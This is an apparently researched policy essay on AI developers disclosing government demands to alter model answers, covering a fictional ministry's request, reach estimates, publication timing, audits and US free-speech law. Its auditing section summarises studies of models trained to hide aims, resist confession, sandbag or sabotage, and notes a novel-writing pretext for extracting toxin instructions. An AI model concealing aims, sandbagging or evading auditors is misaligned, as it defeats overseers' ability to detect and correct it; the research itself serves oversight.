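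Even a complete list of demands would leave out state media absorbed from the web, because no demand is involved. Developers should also publish the estimated share of state media in their pretraining text for each language, since a single average would hide the much higher shares in languages such as Uyghur. A list of the biggest websites in the data wouldn't be enough, because most of the state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues found was not on known government or news sites. The developer would have to compare its training text with known state articles, as those researchers did, and explain its method.

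The developer should also disclose what it did about the material. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) quotes Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine learning specialist at Esade Business School. Carrasco-Farré suggests that developers avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices, and audit models in several languages. A report could state how many copies the developer removed and how much its model's answers about a government still differ between languages.

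Companies may resist, since *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that training data is among the subjects they are most secretive about. But a percentage for each language gives competitors little help. When a government provides a dataset, the developer knows the source and can name it. A government that also insists the developer use the dataset is making a demand.

### A worked entry

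In this hypothetical example, the fictional countries Karvia and Ostrand both claim the Tel Valley. Karvia's foreign ministry asks a foreign AI developer to stop its model from discussing the dispute.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date received | 3 March 2027 |
| Public body | Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Karvia |
| Legal basis | None cited. The letter mentions the developer's pending application for a data centre permit |
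| Wording | "Your model should not discuss the status of the Tel Valley." (Full letter attached) |
| Decision | Partly granted on 24 March 2027. The model still describes both claims, but no longer mentions a court ruling in Ostrand's favour |
| Reason | Concern for the developer's staff in Karvia |
| Stage changed | Post-training |
| Countries affected | All |
| Model versions affected | 6.1, released on 10 May 2027, and a smaller model trained on its answers |
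| Effect on related subjects | Refusals of questions about refugees from the valley rose from 2% to 9% |
| Reach | About 10,000 conversations a day |
| User notice | A line below affected answers in the developer's chatbot, and a paragraph in the system card for business customers |
| Review date | 10 November 2027 |

A typical platform report would list this as one request from Karvia with partial compliance. Readers of the full entry learn that the ministry cited no law but brought up a permit, and that the developer responded by leaving a court ruling out of answers worldwide. They can judge whether concern for staff justified that, and can see that a filter applied only in Karvia might have protected the staff without changing answers in other countries.

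The dates matter because training takes time. A half-yearly report covering January to June would include both the letter and the release, but if the release had slipped to July, readers would learn of the demand before it had changed anything. The developer should update the entry when the new model comes out. If it had refused the request, it would still publish an entry, with the fields on stage, versions and reach marked "no change".

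The developer can provide a notice without finding the exact words that changed, even though the missing court ruling leaves no gap in the text to label. A separate program could recognise that a conversation concerns the Tel Valley and add a line such as "A request from Karvia's government affected how this model answers questions on this subject." OpenAI has promised notices for legally required omissions in its consumer products. The notice in this example would go further, since the ministry cited no law and the line names the government. A company that builds its own product on the model might leave the notice out, so the system card should also include the information.

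On the review date, the developer would decide whether to keep the change, then publish its decision. If it had recorded which training examples it added, it could leave them out when training the next version. If nobody reviews the change by that date, the developer should say so in the entry, so that readers don't assume the restriction has ended.

### Measuring reach

A report that counts demands should also measure their reach, because one demand can affect a great many answers. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with the model and 0.01% of them touch on the Tel Valley. A demand about the valley could then affect 10,000 conversations a day, or about 1.8 million between the release in May and the review in November. A simple count would treat that demand the same as a mayor's request to correct a date in answers about a small town that 20 people ask about each day.

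The reach also depends on where the developer makes the change. Suppose 2 million of the daily conversations take place in Karvia, where a higher share of them, 0.2%, mention the valley. A filter that worked only in Karvia would affect 4,000 conversations a day. Post-training would affect those and another 6,000 in other countries, where the ministry has no authority.

A developer could estimate these figures from a random sample of conversations. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar approach, based on how platforms measure hate speech, for estimating how often users break a developer's rules. The sample must be large if the subject is rare. A sample of 10,000 conversations would contain one about the valley on average, and about 37% of such samples would contain none. A sample of a million would contain about 100, enough to put the daily figure at roughly 8,000 to 12,000.

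There are too many conversations for people to read, so software would have to sort them. If it wrongly flagged just 0.1% of conversations about other subjects, it would produce about 100,000 false matches a day against 10,000 real ones. Staff would need to check some of the flagged conversations, with names and other personal details removed, and correct the estimate. There is a precedent on a much more sensitive subject. According to Georgetown Law (2025), OpenAI appears to have measured the percentage of its users who show signs of certain mental health struggles, such as psychosis and self-harm.

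The figure of 10,000 is also an upper limit, because some people who mention the valley only want a hotel there. The developer could ask the old and new models the same sample of questions and report how many answers changed in substance. If 30% did, the demand would affect about 3,000 answers a day. The developer can't always see conversations in other companies' products, so the report should state which products its estimate covers.

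A demand that reaches few people can still be important. Perhaps only 50 people a day ask about a jailed journalist, but a model that wrongly calls the journalist a terrorist could do serious harm. Readers need to know what the demand is about as well as how many people it reaches.

### When to publish

Immediate publication is the most useful to readers. Voters could learn before an election that a ministry had asked for different answers about a candidate, and researchers could test the old model while it was still available. Other developers that had received the same letter would learn they weren't alone, which might make it easier to refuse. But the developer may still be negotiating, and a government embarrassed by the publicity could punish the company's local staff or block its service. Publishing immediately can also make it harder for the developer to change its position, since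 officials and executives may both not want to back down in public.

Delaying publication reduces these risks but can make a disclosure less useful, depending on the subject. A demand about a decades-old territorial dispute will still be relevant a year later, but news of a demand about an election result may come too late to be useful to voters. Anthropic already waits a year before publishing its ranges for US national security requests, but those requests concern user data. If a demand affects a model's answers, the company could retire that version during a year's delay, before the public learns of the demand.

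Publishing only totals is the safest option for the company and the least informative. An entry such as "Karvia: 3 demands, 2 partly granted" would show growing pressure but not what the demands were about. Nobody could use the totals to write test questions or check whether the developer had described a letter fairly. They would still be much better than the silence of most AI developers today, and they would work well for routine requests that don't need individual entries.

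A sensible default would be for developers to publish full entries within, say, 30 days of a decision, and no later than the release of the changed model. They could delay an entry for up to a year for a stated reason, such as danger to staff, but would publish a placeholder in the meantime. It would give the month, the general subject and the country, or only the region if naming the country would be dangerous. The half-yearly totals would include every demand, even those whose entries were delayed. Orders that forbid a company to mention a demand at all would need separate treatment in law.

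### Would disclosure help people evade safety measures?

Governments sometimes have good reasons to want a model to refuse some requests. Suppose a health agency discovers that a model will explain how to make a toxin if the user pretends to be writing a novel, and asks the developer to fix this. Publishing the agency's request in full would spread the trick, and people could try it on other companies' models.

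That is a good reason to remove the trick from the published letter, but not to hide the request. An entry could state that the agency asked the developer to close a gap in its rules on toxins, and that the developer agreed and changed its post-training. People who want to make toxins would learn almost nothing from this, because they already know that chatbots refuse to help. Similarly, an entry can describe a list of code words that traders in child abuse images use, without printing the words themselves.

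The field for model versions could help people avoid a fix. If an entry lists version 6.1 as the first with the fix, and anyone can still download the weights of version 6.0, readers can work out that they should use 6.0. Developers should be able to withhold the version number in such cases if they give a reason. The risk is smaller for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can retire the old version.

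Political demands are different because disclosure is partly meant to help people get around them. Someone who learns that a model leaves out a court ruling on the Tel Valley can look it up elsewhere. Karvia's ministry might call the restriction a matter of national security, so that claim alone shouldn't justify removing an entry. A developer should have to identify the specific detail that would help someone cause harm, and publish the rest.

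### Would companies blame governments for their own choices?

A company that wants its model to avoid controversy could use a government as an excuse. If a Karvian official remarked at a conference that chatbots should be careful about the Tel Valley, the developer might make its model refuse all questions about both countries and record this as a government demand. Users would then blame Karvia, and the developer would avoid criticism for its own decision.

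A developer may attribute a refusal to government influence when it has another cause, because the cause is often unclear even inside the company. Nicolas Suzor, a member of the Oversight Board, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate due diligence could explain many of the effects the Board measured, without any deliberate censorship. A developer that had failed to test its model on Thai politics might prefer to attribute the model's refusals to Thai law.

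The report should have separate fields for the wording of the government's request and the developer's decision. If a ministry asked about one valley and the model now avoids two countries, readers can then see that the developer went further than it was asked to. The developer should also state whether it had already planned the change, and describe anything it added as company policy. It could send the entry to the ministry before publication and print any reply, since a ministry that never wanted such a broad restriction would have a good reason to object.

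Developers should also publish their own rules, so that people can distinguish government demands from company policy. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues that Congress could require companies to publish the specifications for their systems. It says governments shouldn't decide where a company sets "the ideological dial", but the public should know where it is set. If a developer published a rule against discussing territorial disputes in January, it would have difficulty attributing that rule to a government letter that arrived in March.

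The opposite temptation, to present a government demand as the company's own policy, may be stronger. A company that depends on a government for permits or contracts will often prefer to do this. Similarly, when Meta removed a drill track after an email from the police, the removal was recorded as ordinary enforcement of Meta's rules. Developers should therefore record the demand even when they would have made the change anyway, and let readers decide how much difference the demand made.

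## How could outsiders check such a report?

Outsiders would want to check whether a report is accurate, whether it is complete, and whether each demand it lists changed the model's answers in the way the developer described. No single method covers all three.

### Comparing the report with the company's records

An auditor could check a published entry, such as the one on the fictional Karvian ministry's request about the Tel Valley, against the company's records. The ministry's letter would confirm the date and wording of the request. The instructions for the people who write and rate sample answers would show what the developer asked them to change. The data-filtering rules would show whether the developer also removed text from the pretraining data, and the change log would show which version of the model included the change. The entry is wrong if it describes a partial concession but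 the instructions tell staff to avoid the whole subject.

The auditor should then work in the opposite direction, picking out every change in the change log that affected answers about governments, borders or elections and asking staff why they made it. A change with no matching entry may be the company's own decision or the result of a demand that nobody reported.

This takes far more access than most outside evaluators have. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most of them can use only what ordinary users can. They propose four levels of audit:

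| Level | Duration | Access to records | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's written statements and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Decision records, samples of training logs, some training data, staff interviews | Problems in records they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
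| 3, high | Several years | All training data, internal communications on safety and security, authority to examine anything | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Level 1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, so they would probably accept its word that it had received no other demands. Level 2 is the lowest level with roughly the access a record audit needs, but its auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected that, with enough investment, level 2 would become possible by the middle of the year and level 3 in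 early 2027 at the earliest.

The proposal covers safety and security, and government demands don't fit any of its four risk categories: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Brundage and colleagues accept that others could adopt the framework with a different scope. Including government demands in a level 2 audit might not add much work, since the auditor would already be interviewing policy staff. But at level 3, the auditor would need access to the government affairs team's emails as well as those about safety.

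One of their principles is that auditors should examine the whole company. This is particularly useful here because a developer may have a well-behaved public model and a quite different version for one customer, such as the ChatGPT that OpenAI was reportedly developing for the Emirati government.

Company lawyers often handle letters from governments, so a developer may claim attorney-client privilege to withhold them from auditors, as companies have in the Global Network Initiative's assessments. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. But privilege may well count as adequate justification, and a secrecy order almost certainly would.

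### Asking successive versions the same questions

Outsiders can test models without the company's records if they can still use both the old and new versions. A tester could write pairs of prompts that differ only in the country they name, Karvia or a comparison country, and run them on both versions. If the new version refuses more often for Karvia but not for the comparison country, a general increase in caution is a less likely explanation.

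The number of prompts depends on the size of the change. Testers commonly accept a 5% chance of reporting a change when nothing has changed (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). For a standard test of two proportions, the number of prompts per version is then:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new refusal rates, p̄ is their average, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80%. Suppose refusals about Karvia rise from 14% to 34%, the same gap the Oversight Board found between permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. The top of the fraction is (1.96 × 0.604 + 0.84 × 0.587)², or about 2.81. Dividing by 0.20² gives 70.3, so the tester needs 71 prompts per version.

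Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 prompts per version. This gap is a twentieth as large, which alone would multiply the number of prompts by 400, but rates close to zero vary less from sample to sample, so the number rises only about 33-fold. In the example entry on the Tel Valley, refusals of questions about refugees rose from 2% to 9%, which would take about 166 prompts per version to detect. Because both versions receive the same prompts, a test designed for matched answers could often work with fewer.

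These numbers assume independent prompts. A tester might write 15 prompts, send each one five times and count 75 answers. But if the model refuses a prompt every time, the four repeats add no information about how it treats the subject in general. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of times the tester sends each prompt and ρ measures how alike the answers to one prompt are, from 0 to 1. The 75 answers count as 25 independent ones if ρ is 0.5, and as 15 if ρ is 1. Prompts that differ by a word or two have much the same problem.

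Testers who don't know which subject to suspect will also have to deal with false alarms. If they monitor 200 subjects at the 5% significance level, they should expect about ten with each new version, even if the developer has changed nothing. They can retest the subjects that stand out with new prompts, but the total number of prompts soon reaches many thousands.

Testers also have to keep the apparent user the same across tests. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models standard political questionnaires and changed only who the asker claimed to be. All six leaned left by default. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. A new model version could therefore seem to have shifted politically when only its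 inference about the asker has changed.

Even a large, well-measured change doesn't show its cause, because a new version usually has new training data, sample answers and safety rules.

### Searching a model for concealed aims

A tester who asks fixed questions can easily miss a leaning that appears only in certain conversations. Researchers have planted such leanings in models to practise finding them. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to keep that aim secret. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

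Human teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave it to an AI agent. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were key to success, and outsiders who can only chat with a model could do neither.

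The exercise involved only one hidden aim. For a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, one of which was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. Their AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using chat alone and in 58% with the best additional tool.

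Success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Some had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from sample conversations demonstrating it. When the researchers combined sample conversations with their strongest training against confession, the average success rate across all the tools fell to 22%. A developer that agreed to a ministry's request would probably use sample answers too. But the investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

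Auditors do much better when a model's bad behavior isn't hidden. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and didn't wrongly accuse either of two harmless ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, in which some models had learned to hide their abilities. Auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five with more tools.

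Chinese models provide a more realistic test because nobody planted their censorship for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models often answered falsely but sometimes correctly, so they had evidently learned the facts. The researchers got more truthful answers by dropping the usual chat format, by showing a model examples of truthful answers, or by training it further on honest answers about unrelated subjects. No technique removed all the false answers. The questions also came from 12 subjects already known to be sensitive, so the study didn't test whether the techniques could find a restriction that nobody suspected.

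In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internal activity of two models and looked for patterns found in only one of them, without choosing a subject beforehand. One of the patterns specific to a small Qwen model was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and turning it up or down changed how much the model censored its answers. One of Meta's Llama models had a pattern for American exceptionalism.

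An auditor could compare a developer's old and new versions in the same way and might notice a new leaning towards Karvia that no one had thought to test for. But the method needs the models' weights and can produce false positives. It also can't identify who wanted the leaning. The Llama model, for example, may well have picked up American exceptionalism from ordinary American writing, without any request from the US government.

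### Proving how a model was trained

A developer could let an auditor check the training itself. For example, the developer could save copies of the model at intervals and record which data it used in between. The auditor would then repeat the training for a few intervals and see whether the results match the saved copies. *SciCheck* (2026) notes a serious weakness: a dishonest developer can fabricate records that pass this check for less than the cost of honest training.

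*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a version that is harder to fake. A model learns through a long series of small updates, each based on a batch of data. At each update, the paper's software records a short digital fingerprint of the model and another of the data. Each record depends on the one before, so if someone alters an old record, it no longer matches the later ones. The software then checks a random share of the updates by repeating them. An outsider can later check whether the developer used a particular text, without the developer having to publish its data.

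With this method, a developer could show that it had trained a model on the sample answers it gave the auditor and on nothing else. The strength of the evidence depends on what share of the training updates the software repeats. At the 1% used in the experiments, it would catch a developer that falsified 300 updates about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but one that falsified ten only about 10% of the time. Ten updates could be enough to train the model on 3,000 secret sample answers, at 300 per update. Because post-training is much shorter than pretraining, an auditor could reasonably ask for a far larger share of its updates to be repeated.

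Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with up to about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and it slowed training by at most 19%. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model that Casademunt and colleagues studied, has about 200 times as many parameters. Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer can't tamper with the program that signs the records, even though it runs on the developer's own machines.

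Zero-knowledge proofs would rely less on trust, because they let a developer prove mathematically that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes their use for training as being at the prototype stage. Liu and Sharma think the proofs are usually too slow to be practical, and cite one system that takes up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

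A simpler step would work for models of any size. When a developer releases a model, it could publish digital fingerprints of its post-training instructions, filtering rules and log of government demands. An auditor who later obtained these files could use the fingerprints to check whether anyone had altered them since the release. The fingerprints wouldn't reveal a demand that staff had never written down.

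None of these methods can establish why the developer chose its data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. A developer could prove that it trained a model on a particular file without revealing that the file came from a ministry.

### People inside the company

An auditor can't review a government request made in an unrecorded phone call, but the people who change the model afterwards may know the reason for the change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends clear protections for whistleblowers, partly because insiders can reveal more than developers choose to publish.

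California's general whistleblower law protects employees in every industry from retaliation if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a government agency, or to someone in the company who has authority over them or the power to fix the problem. SB 53, a California law on the most powerful AI models signed in September 2025, also protects some employees who report dangers that break no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself.

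The danger must also be extreme. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, which reproduces the statute, defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. An agreement to avoid discussing the Tel Valley would fall far short of this. A demand to weaken a model's safeguards against biological weapons might qualify, but SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

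An employee who wanted to expose a political demand would therefore have to rely on the general law, but a company often breaks no law by granting an official's informal request. If the company had published a report listing no demands, the employee could argue that the false report deceived consumers. They would need only reasonable cause to believe this, but few people would want to risk their job on an untested argument.

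The list of people an employee may tell also fits these cases poorly. According to FindLaw, SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, and prohibits contracts that would prevent such reports. The list doesn't include journalists or independent auditors. If a federal agency made the demand, an employee who went to a federal authority would be reporting it to the same government.

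Neither law clearly protects contractors, and a California State Assembly committee analysis says that changes to SB 53 removed them from the bill. This gap matters because developers often hire contractors to test models, and some of them could notice an odd instruction about a foreign government. New York's law does cover contractors, according to LawAI. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large developer, although the employee can also sue for damages. A developer could close part of the gap by promising in its contracts that staff and contractors may tell the auditor about an unreported demand.

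### Which check answers which question

| Check | Accuracy | Completeness | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record audit | Strong, because the auditor can compare each entry with the original letter | Partial, because unexplained changes in the log may point to missing entries | Weak, because records show what staff intended |
| Repeated tests | Partial, because results can contradict the developer's description of a change | Partial, and only for subjects someone tests | Strong for answers, but not for their cause |
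| Search for concealed aims | Weak | Partial, because it may expose leanings nobody suspected | Partial, because it doesn't measure how many answers changed |
| Proof of training | Strong for the data and model version, if the method works at full scale | Partial, because it can expose undeclared data but not an undeclared request | None |
| Insiders | Partial, because they can dispute the developer's stated reason | The best chance of exposing an unrecorded call, if someone dares to report it | Weak |

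These checks are more useful together. For example, if outside testers found that a new version refused far more questions about Karvia, an auditor could read the change log for that version and interview the people who worked on it.

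## Should the law require disclosure, and from whom?

A law could require disclosure from the official who makes a demand, the developer who receives it, or both. Requiring officials to report would spare developers from accusing a government they depend on, but American law can't oblige a ministry in Hanoi or Riyadh to publish its demands. A law that applied to developers would cover those demands too. In the United States, though, it would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them.

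### Why secret pressure rarely reaches a judge

American officials may try to persuade a company to suppress speech, but they may not coerce it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a distributor lists of books and magazines it considered unsuitable for people under 18. The commission couldn't punish anyone, but its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the titles, and four publishers sued. The Court ruled that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

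*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) extended the same reasoning to a regulator's offer of leniency. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook unrelated violations at the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this conduct, if true, would be unconstitutional. The claim against Vullo still failed in 2025, when an appeals court decided that the law hadn't been clear enough at the time to make her personally liable.

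In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that two states and five social media users lacked standing, despite a record of some 26,000 pages that included officials' emails to platforms. It did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone. Each user had to link a restriction on their own posts to a particular official's demand and show that it was likely to happen again, and none did. The link was hard to prove because platforms had their own reasons to remove posts about COVID-19 and had started before much of the pressure.

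R Street Institute's *Common Ground on Censorship* (2026) concludes that such rulings have made coercion nearly impossible to prove. That may be slightly too strong, because a dated record of a demand and the resulting change could provide the missing evidence of a link, but only if someone publishes it.

Chatbot users are in an even weaker position, partly because they may never notice that an answer has changed. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* also claimed a right to hear other people's posts, but the Court said that a listener needs a specific connection to the speaker. It is hard to see who a chatbot user could name as the speaker, or what connection the user could claim.

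The developer would have a much better case but may not want to bring it. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary *The JAWBONE Act* (2026) points out that companies are reluctant to accuse the government and tend to say they acted independently. The official may also have left office before the case ends, and an injunction would then be of little use.

### Making officials report

In the United States, one of the simplest proposed duties on officials is in the free-speech group FIRE's draft *Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act* (2024), which would require the White House budget office to publish federal communications with online services about their content within 72 hours. Each entry would name the agency, the date and the company, describe the content at issue, and include a copy or description of the message. It would also give the official's reasons, any working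 relationship with the company, and the statute that authorised the message. FIRE says the Act would cover chatbots and wants similar laws in the states. State laws would matter because the letters about Donald Trump's ranking came from a state attorney general.

The draft SMART Act is too blunt in places. It exempts the routine management of the government's own accounts, but not criminal investigations or classified information. If an FBI agent told a platform about a bomb threat, the report could be published three days later with the suspect's username. The draft also exempts the President and Vice President, whose threats a company might take most seriously. It covers content "published on" a service and the policies that govern it, so it may not cover a request to leave something out of a model's pretraining data. FIRE still offers the draft as one option for Congress.

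A bill by Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, has advanced much further. Cruz announced the idea in September 2025 as part of a framework for AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026), and the two senators introduced the bill in June 2026. On 16 September the Senate Commerce Committee approved it 18 to 10, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). Both houses must still pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, or its sponsors will have to start again.

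As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) has two main parts. The first lets people sue federal agencies and employees who coerce, or try to coerce, a broadcaster, an online service or an AI provider in order to change lawful expression. Plaintiffs could win damages even if the attempt failed. If the government asks the court to dismiss the case, the court could give the plaintiff 30 days to look for evidence and extend that once by up to 30 days. This partly addresses the problem in *Murthy*, but plaintiffs in federal court would still have to show a real injury, which a developer could do more easily than a user.

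The second part is a public log. At least every 120 days, each agency would send a central portal its communications with these companies about their rules or about what they publish or generate. A searchable website would summarise each communication and identify any express or implied request for a change. Spoken communications count, and agencies would rely partly on employees to report their own, so an official who phoned a developer would have to log the call. Every two years, each agency's inspector general would check for omissions. The Cato Institute worries that the early search for evidence could burden defendants in speculative cases, and considers consistent reporting the more complete approach. AEI's *The JAWBONE Act* notes that people could also use the website to find out whether they might be victims.

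The log would still miss several ways governments influence models. It would exclude classified information, material about child sexual abuse, lawful investigations, and directions about an agency's own use of an AI system. Contract terms under the 2025 order against "woke AI" would therefore probably stay out of the log, even if a developer met them by retraining the model that everybody uses. State and foreign officials would have no duty to report.

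The bill is also vaguer about training than about moderation. It explicitly bars officials from coercing a social media platform to change its moderation policy, but for AI it mentions only changes to the information a system generates or provides, and limits on who can interact with it. Pressure to retrain a model would probably count, because retraining changes what the model generates, but a court might have to decide. Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026) describes a clearer House bill, the Preventing AI Censorship Act, which would let citizens sue over pressure to modify training data or model weights in order to filter viewpoints. It covers officials who merely "encourage" such a change, so it might catch ordinary persuasion. But Hageman describes no public log like the Senate bill's, and without one people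 would have no way to discover the requests they could sue over.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted to take AI providers and the portal out of the JAWBONE Act. She argued that, under the bill, it could be illegal for an Energy Department employee to ask a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. The bill exempts the enforcement of existing laws, but there is no federal AI standard to enforce. The committee rejected her amendment 15 to 13, although Cruz promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI.

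Cantwell's example seems to overstate the ban, because the bill as introduced defines coercion as taking, threatening or implying some unfavourable action, and a polite request does none of these. But a court would also consider whether the agency regulates the company and whether the request was private, so a cautious employee might decide not to call. The log would include even a non-coercive request unless it was classified, but an entry recording that the department had raised the subject of uranium enrichment would not explain how to do it.

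Other bills would send reports to Congress. The *Accountability for Government Censorship Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the White House budget office to describe attempts by executive branch employees to censor lawful speech. The *Transparency in Bureaucratic Communications Act* (Congress Docket, 2025) would require inspectors general to report agencies' contacts with certain online platforms.

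| Proposal | Who would report | How it treats model training | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART Act | Federal officials, within 72 hours | Unclear | FIRE's draft |
| JAWBONE Act | Federal agencies, every 120 days | Covers AI providers, but doesn't name training | Passed committee in September 2026 |
| Preventing AI Censorship Act | No reporting duty described; it creates a right to sue | Names training data and weights | Introduced in June 2026 |
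| Accountability for Government Censorship Act | White House budget office, to Congress | Covers censorship of lawful speech in general | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Transparency in Bureaucratic Communications Act | Inspectors general, to Congress | Concerns contacts with online platforms | No action between January 2025 and June 2026 |

Some governments elsewhere already publish information about their own orders. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the national coordinator in each member state must report every year on the number and subjects of the orders its courts and agencies issued against illegal content. A separate EU law requires authorities that order the removal of terrorist content to publish yearly figures. Since 2012, Russia's communications regulator has run a register of blocked sites, which people can search one address at a time, but it has hardly restrained the state.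 All of these systems deal with addresses and posts, so a request to retrain a model would not fit easily into them.

### Making developers report

Congress has considered putting the duty on companies as well. The Washington Times (2021) described a Republican bill that would have required internet companies to report even a government's recommendation to edit, delete or reduce the reach of a post. A company that failed to comply would have risked a fine of $50,000 a day. The bill didn't become law. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026) describes a more recent bill on how AI developers build, train and deploy their models. That bill would be a sensible place for a duty to report government demands.

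Such a duty would have to comply with the rule against compelled speech. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a business to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in its commercial speech, such as fee information in a lawyer's advertisement. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), such a requirement must be reasonably related to the government's purpose and not unduly burdensome. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel noncommercial speech, and few laws survive it.

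California's law on social media reports shows where courts may limit mandatory disclosure. It required large platforms to tell the state attorney general twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other contested categories, and how many posts they had acted on in each. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced a company to take positions on controversial subjects. The court wasn't persuaded that calling the law a transparency measure made it harmless. In 2025, California agreed not to enforce the requirements.

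The counts in California's law failed along with the definitions because companies had to report them by the same contested categories. A law on government demands would do better to require neutral facts, such as the country, the public body, the date, any law the official cited, and whether the developer changed the model. A box marked "censorship" or "disinformation" would invite the same challenge.

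A duty to explain each decision is harder to defend. In 2022, another appeals court found that a Florida law probably went too far by making platforms give users a "thorough rationale" for each moderation decision, but it let most of the law's more general disclosure rules stand. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2024 because the lower courts hadn't considered the full range of services the law covered. The distinction between general disclosure and individual explanations is therefore not settled law, though the reasoning behind it is still useful.

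The newest test of a disclosure law involves California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the datasets used to train their generative AI systems. xAI sued at the end of 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. That early ruling is mildly encouraging for a duty to report government demands, because such reports would reveal much less about how a developer builds its models.

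A developer could still object that a public report it doesn't want to publish isn't commercial speech, or that deciding whether an official's remark was a "demand" takes judgement. In 2019 a third appeals court blocked Maryland from making newspapers' websites publish details of who had bought political advertisements, even though those details were plain facts. The safest law would therefore require the basic facts of each demand and leave the developer's reasons voluntary. In the worked entry on the Tel Valley, the ministry's name, the date and the stage of training are factual, while "concern for the developer's staff in Karvia" is closer to an explanation of editorial policy.

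The choice of enforcer also matters. The 2021 bill relied on the Federal Communications Commission to impose fines. Democrats now complain that its chairman, Brendan Carr, threatens broadcasters over their programmes. A regulator willing to do that could use an investigation of a developer's disclosures to press for changes to the model's answers. A court or an independent auditor would be better, provided it could judge only whether the report was complete, not whether the model's answers were fair.

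### Orders that nobody may mention

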